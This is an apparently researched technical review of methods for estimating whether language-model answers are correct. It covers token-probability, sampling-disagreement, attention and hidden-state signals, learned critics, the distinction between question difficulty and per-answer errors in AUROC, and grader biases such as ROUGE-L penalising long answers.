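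Wrong answers mostly came from traces with higher uncertainty throughout. In most cases, uncertainty also fell less steeply in these traces. The paper's discussion section mistakenly links a steeper slope to errors, but its abstract and detailed analysis both link the steeper decline to correct traces. Linearity was a less consistent signal. Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but in incorrect traces for the reasoning models.

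To compare level with slope, Grünefeld and colleagues added up the absolute coefficients for each group. The three means had the largest share near the start of a trace, and the share of slope and linearity grew as the critic received more of it. But these features overlap by construction. If uncertainty is high in the first quarter of a trace and low in the last, the slope is almost certainly negative, so a logistic regression can shift weight between the slope and the means with little effect on its predictions. The researchers tested each type of uncertainty alone but didn't test levels and slopes separately, so their results don't show how much the slope adds.

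The probability of the final answer was less sensitive to the model's parameters when the answer was wrong, which is the opposite of the pattern in the other measures. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that an answer is close to the training data, so a model may take poorly supported steps towards a familiar wrong answer. This resembles the errors about Sarita Adve and other well-known names, but the interpretation depends on a rough approximation of how much the training data support an answer.

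On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens predicted correctness almost as well as full traces, with a best AUROC of 0.801 compared with 0.807. A system could therefore abandon an unpromising attempt before the model finishes it. But GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and for models that don't write long reasoning, 300 tokens may be most of the solution.

Results were much weaker on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. Logistic regression averaged 0.639 and was close to guessing for the two smallest models that don't specialise in reasoning. Grünefeld and colleagues note that GSM8K is older and probably appears in the models' training data, so ProntoQA may be the better guide to unfamiliar problems.

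### Adding disagreement between samples

Token features work poorly when a model is confidently wrong. Sampling several answers may reveal some of these errors if the answers disagree. Pawar and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, using seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions.

Disagreement alone missed many errors, because the ten sampled answers to a question often shared the same wrong meaning, which makes semantic entropy zero. This happened in 39% of the hallucinations on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% of those on a set of synthetic financial texts with similar names and figures.

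Token probabilities helped identify some hallucinations even when all ten answers to a question agreed. For these questions, the median of Pawar and colleagues' simple token score was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers in six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median for sound answers, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative score.

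The researchers then compared five families of methods on 26 model-dataset combinations. CoCoA is a fixed score that multiplies the uncertainty of one answer by its average difference in meaning from the other sampled answers. The gated method uses semantic entropy when the samples disagree and a classifier on token features when they don't. The stacked classifier uses both token and semantic features for every question.

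| Family | Best or tied for best |
|---|---|
| Stacked classifier | 11 |
| CoCoA | 7 |
| Simple token score | 5 |
| Gated method | 3 |
| Semantic scores alone | 1 |

The stacked classifier was also within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of the 26 comparisons, so it seems a sensible default for anyone with graded answers. However, on every dataset the winning method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's, so many of these wins could be due to chance.

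None of the 13 methods in these families was a classifier trained on token features alone for every question, so the stacked classifier may have done well because of its semantic features or because it was trained on labels. The comparison shows that the combination is useful, but not how much disagreement adds.

The most useful signal depended on the type of question. On the finance and law questions, where an error may change only the year in a date, token confidence was the best signal for separating hallucinations from sound answers in 15 of 23 settings. On SQuAD, response length was the strongest feature, possibly because the task calls for short answers. Disagreement was most informative on AmbigQA, but it isn't always a sign of error there. For a question about how many members a criminal jury has, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

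Increasing the randomness of sampling didn't reliably help. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 improved the stacked classifiers' average AUROC from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA. Among sample sizes from 3 to 20, ten gave the best average over the six text datasets, though the best size varied between datasets.

### Attention as a rival signal

The internal activations of a model offer alternatives to output probabilities. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. At each token, every attention head distributes weights *pⱼ* over the text so far, and these weights sum to 1. The score for one head at one token is

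1 − Σ *pⱼ*²

This measure is 0 if the attention head puts all its weight on one token, 0.75 if it divides the weight equally among four, and 0.99 if it divides it equally among 100. Like entropy, it measures how spread out a distribution is, but the distribution is over tokens already in the text, not candidates for the next token.

The formula comes from an argument about training. An attention head converts raw scores into weights *pⱼ*. If one raw score changes slightly, its own weight changes at a rate of *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*), and these rates sum to 1 − Σ *pⱼ*² over all tokens. When this sum is low, small changes in the scores barely alter the head's attention. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training produces such stable patterns for associations the model has learned well, so diffuse attention, which gives a high sum, should accompany wrong answers.

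The first part of the argument was tested on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, with 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, the score fell further on the questions whose right answers had gained the most probability than on the middle 80% of questions. The difference was consistent but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. It supports the direction of the argument but is far too small to explain why answers are right or wrong.

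Averaged over heads and tokens, the score needs no graded answers and adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Across five models and five datasets it had a mean AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.646 for token entropy and 0.655 for stated confidence. The average depends heavily on which models are in it:

| Target model | Token entropy | Attention spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.580 | 0.815 |
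| Qwen3-8B | 0.628 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.576 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.723 | 0.536 |

Of the five models tested, attention is by far the best predictor on the three from the Qwen3 family and only slightly the best on Gemma. On Llama it is close to guessing, while token entropy works well. Ostmeier and colleagues note that Llama is the only model of the five that doesn't write out its thinking, but they don't settle on an explanation for the difference. Response length may explain part of it. Attention can spread more widely over a longer text, and the test data included responses that ran out of tokens. If those responses were usually long and wrong, the attention score would predict their errors without measuring anything about what the model had learned.

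A logistic regression trained on the separate scores of all the attention heads reached an AUROC of 0.867 on new questions from its training datasets, and one trained on final-layer hidden states reached 0.868. Attention therefore has no advantage on familiar data when labels are available. The comparison on unfamiliar datasets is unclear because the paper reports an AUROC of 0.739 for the hidden-state regression in its main text and 0.62 in an appendix.

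### Whether models know when they are wrong

Much of the interest in internal signals comes from the idea that a model has private information about its own correctness. To test this, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B as critics on graded MMLU responses. Each model learned to judge its own responses and the other's, either from the question alone or from the question and the response.

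| Critic | Target model | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better critic for both target models, most likely because it answers more questions correctly itself (83.5% on MMLU, compared with 78.3% for Llama). Averaging over the two critics cancels out this difference in ability. Given the response, critics average 0.813 on their own answers and 0.830 on the other model's. Given only the question, they average 0.755 and 0.743, so any advantage in predicting their own correctness is very small.

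Fine-tuning could have erased some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also asked five smaller models, without training them, to judge their own and one another's responses. The mean AUROC was 0.685 when models judged their own responses and 0.694 when they judged those of other models. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's responses, including its own.

If self-knowledge matters so little, one critic should work for many target models. A Qwen3-8B critic fine-tuned on the graded MMLU responses of eight models had a higher AUROC for every model than critics trained on one target model each, with an average of 0.866 compared with 0.825. The shared critic also learned from eight times as many graded responses as each separate critic, which probably explains some of the gain.

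They then measured what the critics used by adding information in steps. The results below are for predictions about Llama3.1-8B.

| Input | Critic for one model | Shared critic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question, letter and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

About two thirds of the single-model critic's gain over guessing comes from the question alone. The chosen letter adds 0.075, presumably because the critic can compare it with what it learned in training. The full response adds another 0.047, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4".

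The last step covers more than phrasing, because the responses contain explanations and working as well as hedges. They averaged 198 tokens, and some mathematical ones exceeded 1,000. A critic may therefore detect an error in the reasoning or respond to the length. Measuring the effect of tone alone would require rewording the responses without changing their content.

Several studies of hidden states seem to contradict these results. On TriviaQA, the random forests that Liu, Jain and colleagues trained on features from all layers had a mean AUROC of 0.81 over six models. Asking the same models how confident they were in their answers gave 0.64. On MMLU, the figures were 0.80 and 0.57.

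In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of 11 models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 and far outperformed both P(True) and semantic entropy. Every question came with both correct and incorrect answers, so the probes could not have achieved this result by detecting which questions are hard. On ordinary factual questions, the probes only matched the output-based scores.

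The random forests learned from thousands of graded answers, while the prompted models had none, so the forests' advantage reflects both their access to hidden states and their training. When Xiao and colleagues compared critics with the same training status, either both trained or both untrained, the self-advantage mostly disappeared.

Cho and colleagues also gave their models answers from the dataset, not answers the models had written. Their probes show that hidden states help distinguish true statements from false ones, which is knowledge about the world. A model with this knowledge can still be a worse judge of its own answers than a stronger model that knows more. It can also fail to use information in its hidden states when asked about its confidence. The public summary of *Generalized Correctness Models* limits its negative finding to "several settings we test". Those settings involved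 models reading text and did not include probes of a model's hidden states while it wrote its answer.

A direct test would take two models of similar ability and train identical probes on the same graded answers. One probe would use the hidden states of the model that wrote each answer, and the other would use those of the second model as it read the answer. If the writer's hidden states gave better predictions whichever model wrote the answers, they would contain information about correctness that the reader's lack. In one case from the closest existing comparison, a critic using Gemma-7B's hidden states predicted the correctness of LLaMA2-7B's trivia answers better than one using LLaMA2's own. But Gemma is the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate self-knowledge.

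Token probabilities need a similar test. They improved LARS considerably, so they clearly added information that LARS couldn't get from the text. But LARS is very small and probably couldn't answer many of the questions itself. Adding the target model's token probabilities to a critic as capable as Xiao and colleagues' would show whether they still help when the critic can answer more of the questions itself.

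## Telling hard questions from wrong answers

An AUROC pooled over many questions does not show whether a score detects wrong answers or only hard questions. Researchers need several answers to each question to tell the difference, and a few recent studies have collected them.

### Two measures

Suppose the target model answers question *q* several times. Let *r_q* be the fraction of these answers that are correct and *f̄_q* their average score. Within-question discrimination is an AUROC calculated for one question at a time:

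*W_q* = P( *f*(correct answer to *q*) > *f*(incorrect answer to *q*) )

Ties count as half. Zhou and colleagues average *W_q* over questions, weighting each equally. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are excluded, because they have no pair of right and wrong answers to compare.

Cross-question discrimination compares the average scores of two questions, *q* and *q′*:

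*C* = P( *f̄_q* > *f̄_q′*, given that *r_q* > *r_q′* )

The concordance index, or C-index, is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers more accurately also has the higher average score. A value of 0.5 again means guessing. Difficulty here is specific to one target model, since different questions may be hard for another model.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model answers the first question correctly nine times and the second only once. A score gives 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second. *C* is then 1, but *W_q* is 0.5 for both questions, because all the answers to a question are tied. Pooling the 20 answers gives ten correct and ten incorrect ones, which form 100 pairs:

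| Correct answer is to | Incorrect answer is to | Pairs | Counted as correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Question 2 | 81 | 81 |
| Question 1 | Question 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.9, yet the score is useless for choosing among the ten answers to either question.

### Why a pooled AUROC mostly compares questions

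The table already contains the general formula. Let *c_q* and *w_q* be the numbers of correct and incorrect answers to question *q*. The number of pairs in which both answers are to the same question is

*N*_same = Σ *c_q* *w_q*

and the total number of pairs is *N* = (Σ *c_q*)(Σ *w_q*). The other *N*_diff = *N* − *N*_same pairs contain answers to different questions. If the score correctly orders a fraction *A*_same of the same-question pairs and *A*_diff of the different-question pairs, then

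pooled AUROC = (*N*_same *A*_same + *N*_diff *A*_diff) / *N*

In the example, *A*_same is 0.5 over 18 pairs and *A*_diff is 81/82 over the other 82, which gives 0.9 again.

Real benchmarks have far more than two questions, so same-question pairs get much less weight. With *Q* questions and an equal number of answers to each, their share is

*N*_same / *N* = (1/*Q*) × [mean of *r_q*(1 − *r_q*)] / [*r̄*(1 − *r̄*)]

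where *r̄* is the model's overall accuracy. The second factor is never above 1, and it shrinks as the questions become more unequal in difficulty. Same-question pairs therefore make up at most 1/*Q* of the total, which is 3.3% for a benchmark of 30 questions and 0.1% for one of 1,000. Sampling more answers to each question does not change this.

A score that reflects only question difficulty can reach a fairly high AUROC. Suppose a model's accuracy is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and each answer's score is the model's accuracy on that question. The pooled AUROC is then 5/6, or about 0.83, even though the score cannot tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

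A high *A*_diff does not prove that a score measures only difficulty, because a perfect detector of wrong answers would also order every pair from different questions correctly. Only same-question pairs rule out difficulty as the explanation.

### Token certainty

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of pair for their five open reasoning models. Each model answered each of the 258 questions 512 times. Sixty questions came from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 198 came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The table shows the results for the mean logit gap over the whole response.

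| Target model | Same-question pairs | Different-question pairs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

Pairs of answers to different questions made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC almost equals the AUROC for those pairs. If the AUROC for same-question pairs rose from 0.583 to a perfect 1 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.799 to 0.803. Gemma 4-26B has a pooled AUROC of 0.763, even though its score does no better than chance at telling correct from wrong answers to the same question.

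More familiar scores did worse. Entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.707 but only 0.509 on same-question pairs, and the log-probability of the top token had 0.697 and 0.507. For Gemma 4-26B, top-token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.416 on same-question pairs, which means the less certain answer was right more often. AUROC was higher on different-question pairs than on same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

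The logit gap's average within-question AUROC is 0.615 when every question counts equally and 0.583 when every pair of right and wrong answers to the same question counts equally. Counting pairs equally gives most weight to questions with an even split of outcomes. A question with 256 right and 256 wrong answers supplies 65,536 pairs, while one with 511 right answers and 1 wrong answer supplies 511. The logit gap therefore tends to work less well on the evenly split questions.

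The cross-question index for the logit gap was 0.740, well above the within-question index of 0.615, but part of this difference comes from which questions each index covers. The cross-question index includes questions that a model always or never gets right, which are the easiest to tell apart and which the within-question index must exclude. Zhou and colleagues recalculated the cross-question index using only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which left 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question. The index fell to 0.666. The remaining advantage of 0.051 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.112, so it could be due to chance. For Gemma 4-26B, the index was lower across questions (0.498) than within them (0.568). For entropy and the top token's log-probability, the average cross-question advantage remained clear.

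The cross-question index has another advantage because it compares averages of 512 scores, while the within-question measure compares single scores, which are noisier. The data show that pooled results on ordinary benchmarks, which mix easy and hard questions, greatly overstate how well certainty separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question, but they are not enough to conclude that certainty is inherently a measure of difficulty.

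### Early and late tokens

Difficulty and correctness also affect different parts of a trace. Here are the logit gap results when Zhou and colleagues averaged it over only the first or last 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens scored | Cross-question index | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The first 1,000 tokens of a response predict a question's difficulty almost as well as the whole response. Even the first 500 give a cross-question index of 0.691, so a system can use them to decide how many answers to sample. But they contain no measurable information about which attempts at a question will succeed, perhaps because attempts begin in much the same way and go wrong later.

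The within-question signal in late windows seems to come from the text around the final answer as well as from the model's certainty about the answer itself. When Zhou and colleagues removed the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.626 to 0.628. When they divided the summary that follows the reasoning into quarters, the AUROC rose from 0.537 in the first quarter to 0.621 in the last, though the quarters differ in content as well as position.

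The late signal is weak and inconsistent. The best result for any window length was 0.651, using the last 5% of the trace. Using the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response improved the logit gap's results in only nine of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and it made the average for Gemma 4-26B worse. For entropy, it helped in 14 of 15 but only raised the average from 0.532 to 0.589.

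### The probability of a whole answer

The log-probability of a whole answer shows a similar divide. Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested it in *When are likely answers right?* on models of up to eight billion parameters from three families. Their six benchmarks covered mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, code and instruction following.

For each benchmark, the researchers sorted the answers into ten equal groups by log-probability and measured the correlation between a group's average log-probability and its accuracy. The correlations were mostly positive for post-trained models and strongest on MATH500, a set of math problems. Those for base models varied more and were negative on the instruction-following benchmark. Correlations also tended to be higher where a model was more accurate.

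Grouping answers removes most of the noise, so these correlations overstate the underlying signal. If accuracy rises in equal steps from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation between accuracy and group rank is 1, but an AUROC calculated from the groups would be only about 0.54.

Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each prompt and calculated the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness within each set. Across many prompts, these correlations were spread evenly around zero, and MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average. The correlation tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, but it varied a lot. These results call for some caution because the sampling temperature was low, at 0.25, which makes the 32 answers more alike and so harder to tell apart by log-probability. The main tests also limited answers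 to 3,072 tokens and used Qwen3 with its thinking mode off, so they are weaker evidence about long reasoning traces.

Zenn and Geiping also adjusted the sampling methods so that the models wrote more probable answers. This raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. The positive correlations within benchmarks give no reason to expect an improvement if they come from easy questions having more probable answers, because a new sampling method replaces one answer with another answer to the same question.

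### Learned critics

Training can produce a score that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question much better, but pooled AUROC still does not show when it has done so. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. Its critic is a value network, which predicts at each token how likely the answer in progress is to turn out correct. Some forms of reinforcement learning normally use these predictions during training to judge whether an answer went better or worse than expected. The critic started from the same four-billion-parameter model as the target model and learned from 563,200 graded answers to mathematical problems.

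Li and colleagues then took 1,024 answers, eight for each of 128 problems, and cut them off at different lengths. The critic had to predict from each fragment whether the full answer would be correct. On 46 of the problems, some of the eight answers were correct and others were wrong.

| Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Share of score variance between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
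| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% |

After 256 tokens, the critic gives nearly the same score to every attempt at a problem, yet its pooled AUROC is already 0.958. Over the next 3,840 tokens, it goes from near chance to good at ranking attempts at the same problem, while the pooled AUROC changes by only 0.018. The pooled AUROC alone therefore understates how much the critic gains from reading the rest of the answer.

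Checking finished answers does not fully explain the rise, because the critic's within-problem AUROC was 0.844 among attempts that had not yet produced an answer at 4,096 tokens, though this comes from only 30 problems. Attempts that reached the target model's 5,120-token limit were rarely correct, so the critic may partly be predicting whether an attempt will finish in time. A larger test with 32 answers to each of 512 problems supports this, since the within-problem AUROC was 0.837 for all attempts but 0.746 for those that finished. Even so, ranking attempts from shortest to longest gave only 0.583.

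Memorization may also partly explain the high pooled figure for short fragments. The critic's training used about 70,000 prompts from a set of roughly 17,000 problems, so the critic saw each problem about four times on average. If the test problems came from the same set, it could have memorized which ones were hard, and perhaps some of the right answers.

### Different models, same question

To find out how much of Pinocchio's pooled AUROC of 0.863 came from question difficulty, Hayes and colleagues selected the 397 test questions that at least one of its source models got right and at least one got wrong, which had 2,389 answers in total. When computed within each question and then averaged, the AUROC was 0.726. A score based only on difficulty would get 0.5.

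A permutation test confirmed that this was not luck. Hayes and colleagues kept Pinocchio's scores fixed and shuffled the correct and incorrect labels among the answers to each question. This preserves each question's difficulty but breaks any link between the scores and which of its answers are correct. The pooled AUROC on the 397 questions, 0.742, was higher than in every shuffled version. On these questions the pooled and within-question figures are close, probably because the selection removes questions that all the models get right or all get wrong.

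The answers in this test come from different models. If one model is usually right when another is wrong, a critic can do well by recognising which model wrote the answer. Pinocchio's prompt names the model, so Hayes and colleagues scored each answer again with the other models' names attached. The AUROC was still 0.705, so the name alone doesn't explain the result. But changing the name doesn't change the writing style, and a critic could learn to recognise the style of stronger models. Ruling this out would require several answers from one model to the same question, as in the mathematical tests by Li and colleagues.

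Hayes and colleagues also deleted the question from the prompt, and the AUROC fell only from 0.863 to 0.805. They take this as evidence that Pinocchio relies mainly on the answer and does not just estimate the question's difficulty. This test is weaker than the one on disagreements because Pinocchio could still estimate difficulty without the question. An answer usually reveals a good deal about the question, and the prompt still included the benchmark's name.

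### Locating the error

Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is different from knowing where it went wrong. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a value network alongside another four-billion-parameter model. The value network's predictions at the last token had a pooled AUROC of 0.881 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, and above 0.90 on AIME.

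Wu and colleagues then tracked how the predictions changed during an answer. The predicted chance of success fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. It also fell when the model resorted to guessing or used up tokens without making progress. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not during the steps that led to that conclusion. The critic seemed to respond to signs in the text that an attempt was going well or badly, without checking the mathematics. Wu and colleagues observed this informally, giving two examples, and did not measure how often it happens.

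Their explanation is that training taught the critic to predict the final outcome, not the correctness of each step. This explanation is incomplete, because most serious mistakes also lower the chance of a correct final answer. Suppose an attempt has a 70% chance of success before a mistake, and the model catches and repairs such mistakes 40% of the time. The chance falls to about 28% as soon as the mistake occurs. A critic that recognised the mistake would lower its prediction there, even if it was trained only to predict the outcome. If its prediction drops only at the contradiction, the critic probably missed the mistake.

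Pinocchio has the same limitation. When Hayes and colleagues used it to judge individual steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53. It had learned from labels for whole answers, which don't directly show which step is wrong.

### Predicting success before there is an answer

Some critics, such as P(IK) and linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, make their prediction before the target model writes anything. They therefore cannot rank answers to the same question. Linear probes trained on trivia in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters have also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, but they transferred poorly to mathematical reasoning.

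A critic that makes its prediction after the first few tokens of reasoning could in principle do better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each synthetic logic puzzle, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules.

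Keeping answers out of the text was difficult. An earlier version of the test used everything before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but 56% of the gradable responses on one set of puzzles already contained the correct conclusion by that point. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens and excludes any response that contains an answer in those tokens.

On the first set of puzzles, a linear probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Accounting for puzzle difficulty weakens this as evidence that the hidden states encode in advance whether the answer will be correct. On a second set of 1,164 new puzzles, the baseline also used facts about each puzzle, such as its length, the number of rules and the number of proof steps.

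| Input, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and puzzle features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The puzzle features closed the whole gap between token confidence and hidden states. Adding hidden states to the stronger baseline improved it by 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline was generous because it included the identity of the correct option, which no real system would know.

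Comparing answers to the same puzzle removes differences in difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe detects something besides difficulty, and does so much earlier than the token certainty that Zhou and colleagues studied. However, these responses had at most 448 tokens, so 48 tokens can be a sizeable part of an attempt.

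The probe may be detecting haste. In a larger collection of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came first. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came first and in 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that looked only at the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75% on the original 73 pairs. The signal is therefore visible in the text and does not require information found only in the hidden states. The probe was right in only 53% of the pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% with a closely related model on the same logic puzzles. Both confidence intervals include 50%, so neither result shows that the effect exists outside the original model and task.

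### Which uses need which kind

A question's difficulty is good evidence for some decisions. In the example with two questions, rejecting every answer with a score of 0 raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. If a system gives one answer per question and has to decide when to abstain, ask a person or use a stronger model, it doesn't matter whether a low score reflects a hard question or a visible mistake.

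For these uses, a pooled AUROC is informative as long as the test questions have the same mix of difficulty as the questions the system will receive. The score that consists only of difficulty has an AUROC of 0.83 when the model's accuracy varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, but its AUROC would fall to 0.57 if users asked only questions on which accuracy is between 0.4 and 0.6. A company that already sends its easy questions to a cheaper model could see a similar drop with the same critic.

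The logit gap's same-question figure of 0.583 means that, given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it would pick the right one about 58% of the time, only a little better than chance. The critic from Li and colleagues would do so about 84% of the time on the mathematical problems used in their study.

Weighted voting also depends on within-question discrimination, because the weights only matter if they differ between answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by probability usually did worse than counting every answer equally. Zhou and colleagues had more success with ranks based on certainty over the last 500 tokens, which improved accuracy by about one percentage point with 256 sampled answers per question. Even a perfect ranking may not change the result of a vote. If four of five answers give the same wrong value with a weight of 1 each, and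 the one right answer has a weight of 2, the wrong value still wins by 4 to 2.

A score used as a reward in reinforcement learning must meet the same requirement. Many training methods compare several answers to one question and reinforce those with above-average rewards. A score that measures only difficulty gives all the answers the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the score tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right answers to the same question, as the top token's log-probability was for Gemma 4-26B, training on it would reinforce wrong answers more often than right ones.

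The wording of a warning to users should depend on what the score detects. A difficulty score can justify telling them that the model often gets questions like this one wrong, but not that this particular answer is wrong. In the two-question example, the only right answer to the second question scores 0, and the only wrong answer to the first scores 1.

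## Shortcuts a critic can learn

Question difficulty is one of many cues that can raise a critic's AUROC without helping it recognise a wrong answer. A critic learns by minimising its average loss on graded answers, so it can use any input that correlates with the grade, whatever the reason.

Suppose a critic trains on 500 answers from each of two benchmarks, and the target model is right 90% of the time on the first and 50% of the time on the second. Predicting the overall accuracy of 0.7 for every answer gives a loss of 0.611. Predicting 0.9 for the first benchmark and 0.5 for the second gives a loss of 0.509 and an AUROC of 0.74, and a critic can do this without reading any of the answers. The loss alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from recognising the benchmark or from spotting errors. Recognising a benchmark is much easier than checking a proof, so a small critic will probably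 learn to do that first.

The benchmark a question comes from is a shortcut here, because it correlates with correctness in the critic's data but doesn't depend on whether the particular answer is right. Testing the critic on new questions from the same two benchmarks won't expose the problem, since the correlation holds there too.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives an extreme case. The SelfAware dataset is meant to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge, but it counts questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model, regardless of what the model knows. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score by recognising the type of question, without any information about the model.

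### Graders that mark down long answers

A grader can create a shortcut by making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The common version of ROUGE-L counts the words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and computes

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

If the reference is "Mary Shelley", the answer "Mary Shelley" scores 1. "The author of Frankenstein was Mary Shelley" scores 4/9, or 0.44, and is marked wrong at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Even at a cut-off of 0.3, any correct answer of 12 words or more is marked wrong.

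Santilli and colleagues asked models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, the situation where this matters most. Four people judged each of 450 answers. Their agreement with a judge model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.80 to 0.85. Their agreement with ROUGE-L was about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3, and 0 with a cut-off of 0.5.

Such errors do more harm when the score under test also depends on length. Take 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with 70 right answers in each group, and a grader that wrongly rejects 20 of the right long ones:

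| Answers | Actually right | Graded correct | Graded incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 long | 70 | 50 | 50 |

A score that prefers short answers has an AUROC of 0.60 against the grader's labels, because it orders 3,500 of the 9,600 pairs correctly by those labels and ties on another 4,600. Its AUROC for predicting whether the answers are actually correct is 0.50, because length is unrelated to correctness here.

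On the same labels, a detector that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.875, because it would be marked wrong on the 20 rejected answers. A critic that separated them equally well but had also learned the grader's bias against long answers would score 0.95. Training on these labels therefore rewards learning the bias, even for a critic that can already tell right from wrong.

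Random grading errors are less harmful. Let *a* be the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of answers graded incorrect that really are incorrect. If the errors have nothing to do with the score, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.85, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the methods' ranking stays the same. If the errors and the score both depend on length, each method's AUROC shifts by a different amount, and the ranking can change.

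In experiments comparing eight scores on four models and four datasets, answer length alone was competitive when the grader used word overlap or text similarity, but came last when the grader was a judge model. Trained critics also picked up the length bias. A probe trained on ROUGE labels gave scores whose correlation with answer length was 0.7 in magnitude, compared with 0.0 for a probe trained on a judge model's labels.

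*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found similar reversals with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of Mistral's perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 with labels from a judge model. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC instead rose from 0.733 to 0.789 with the judge's labels. The paper also tested repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. Four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964, presumably because the labels then depended even more on length.

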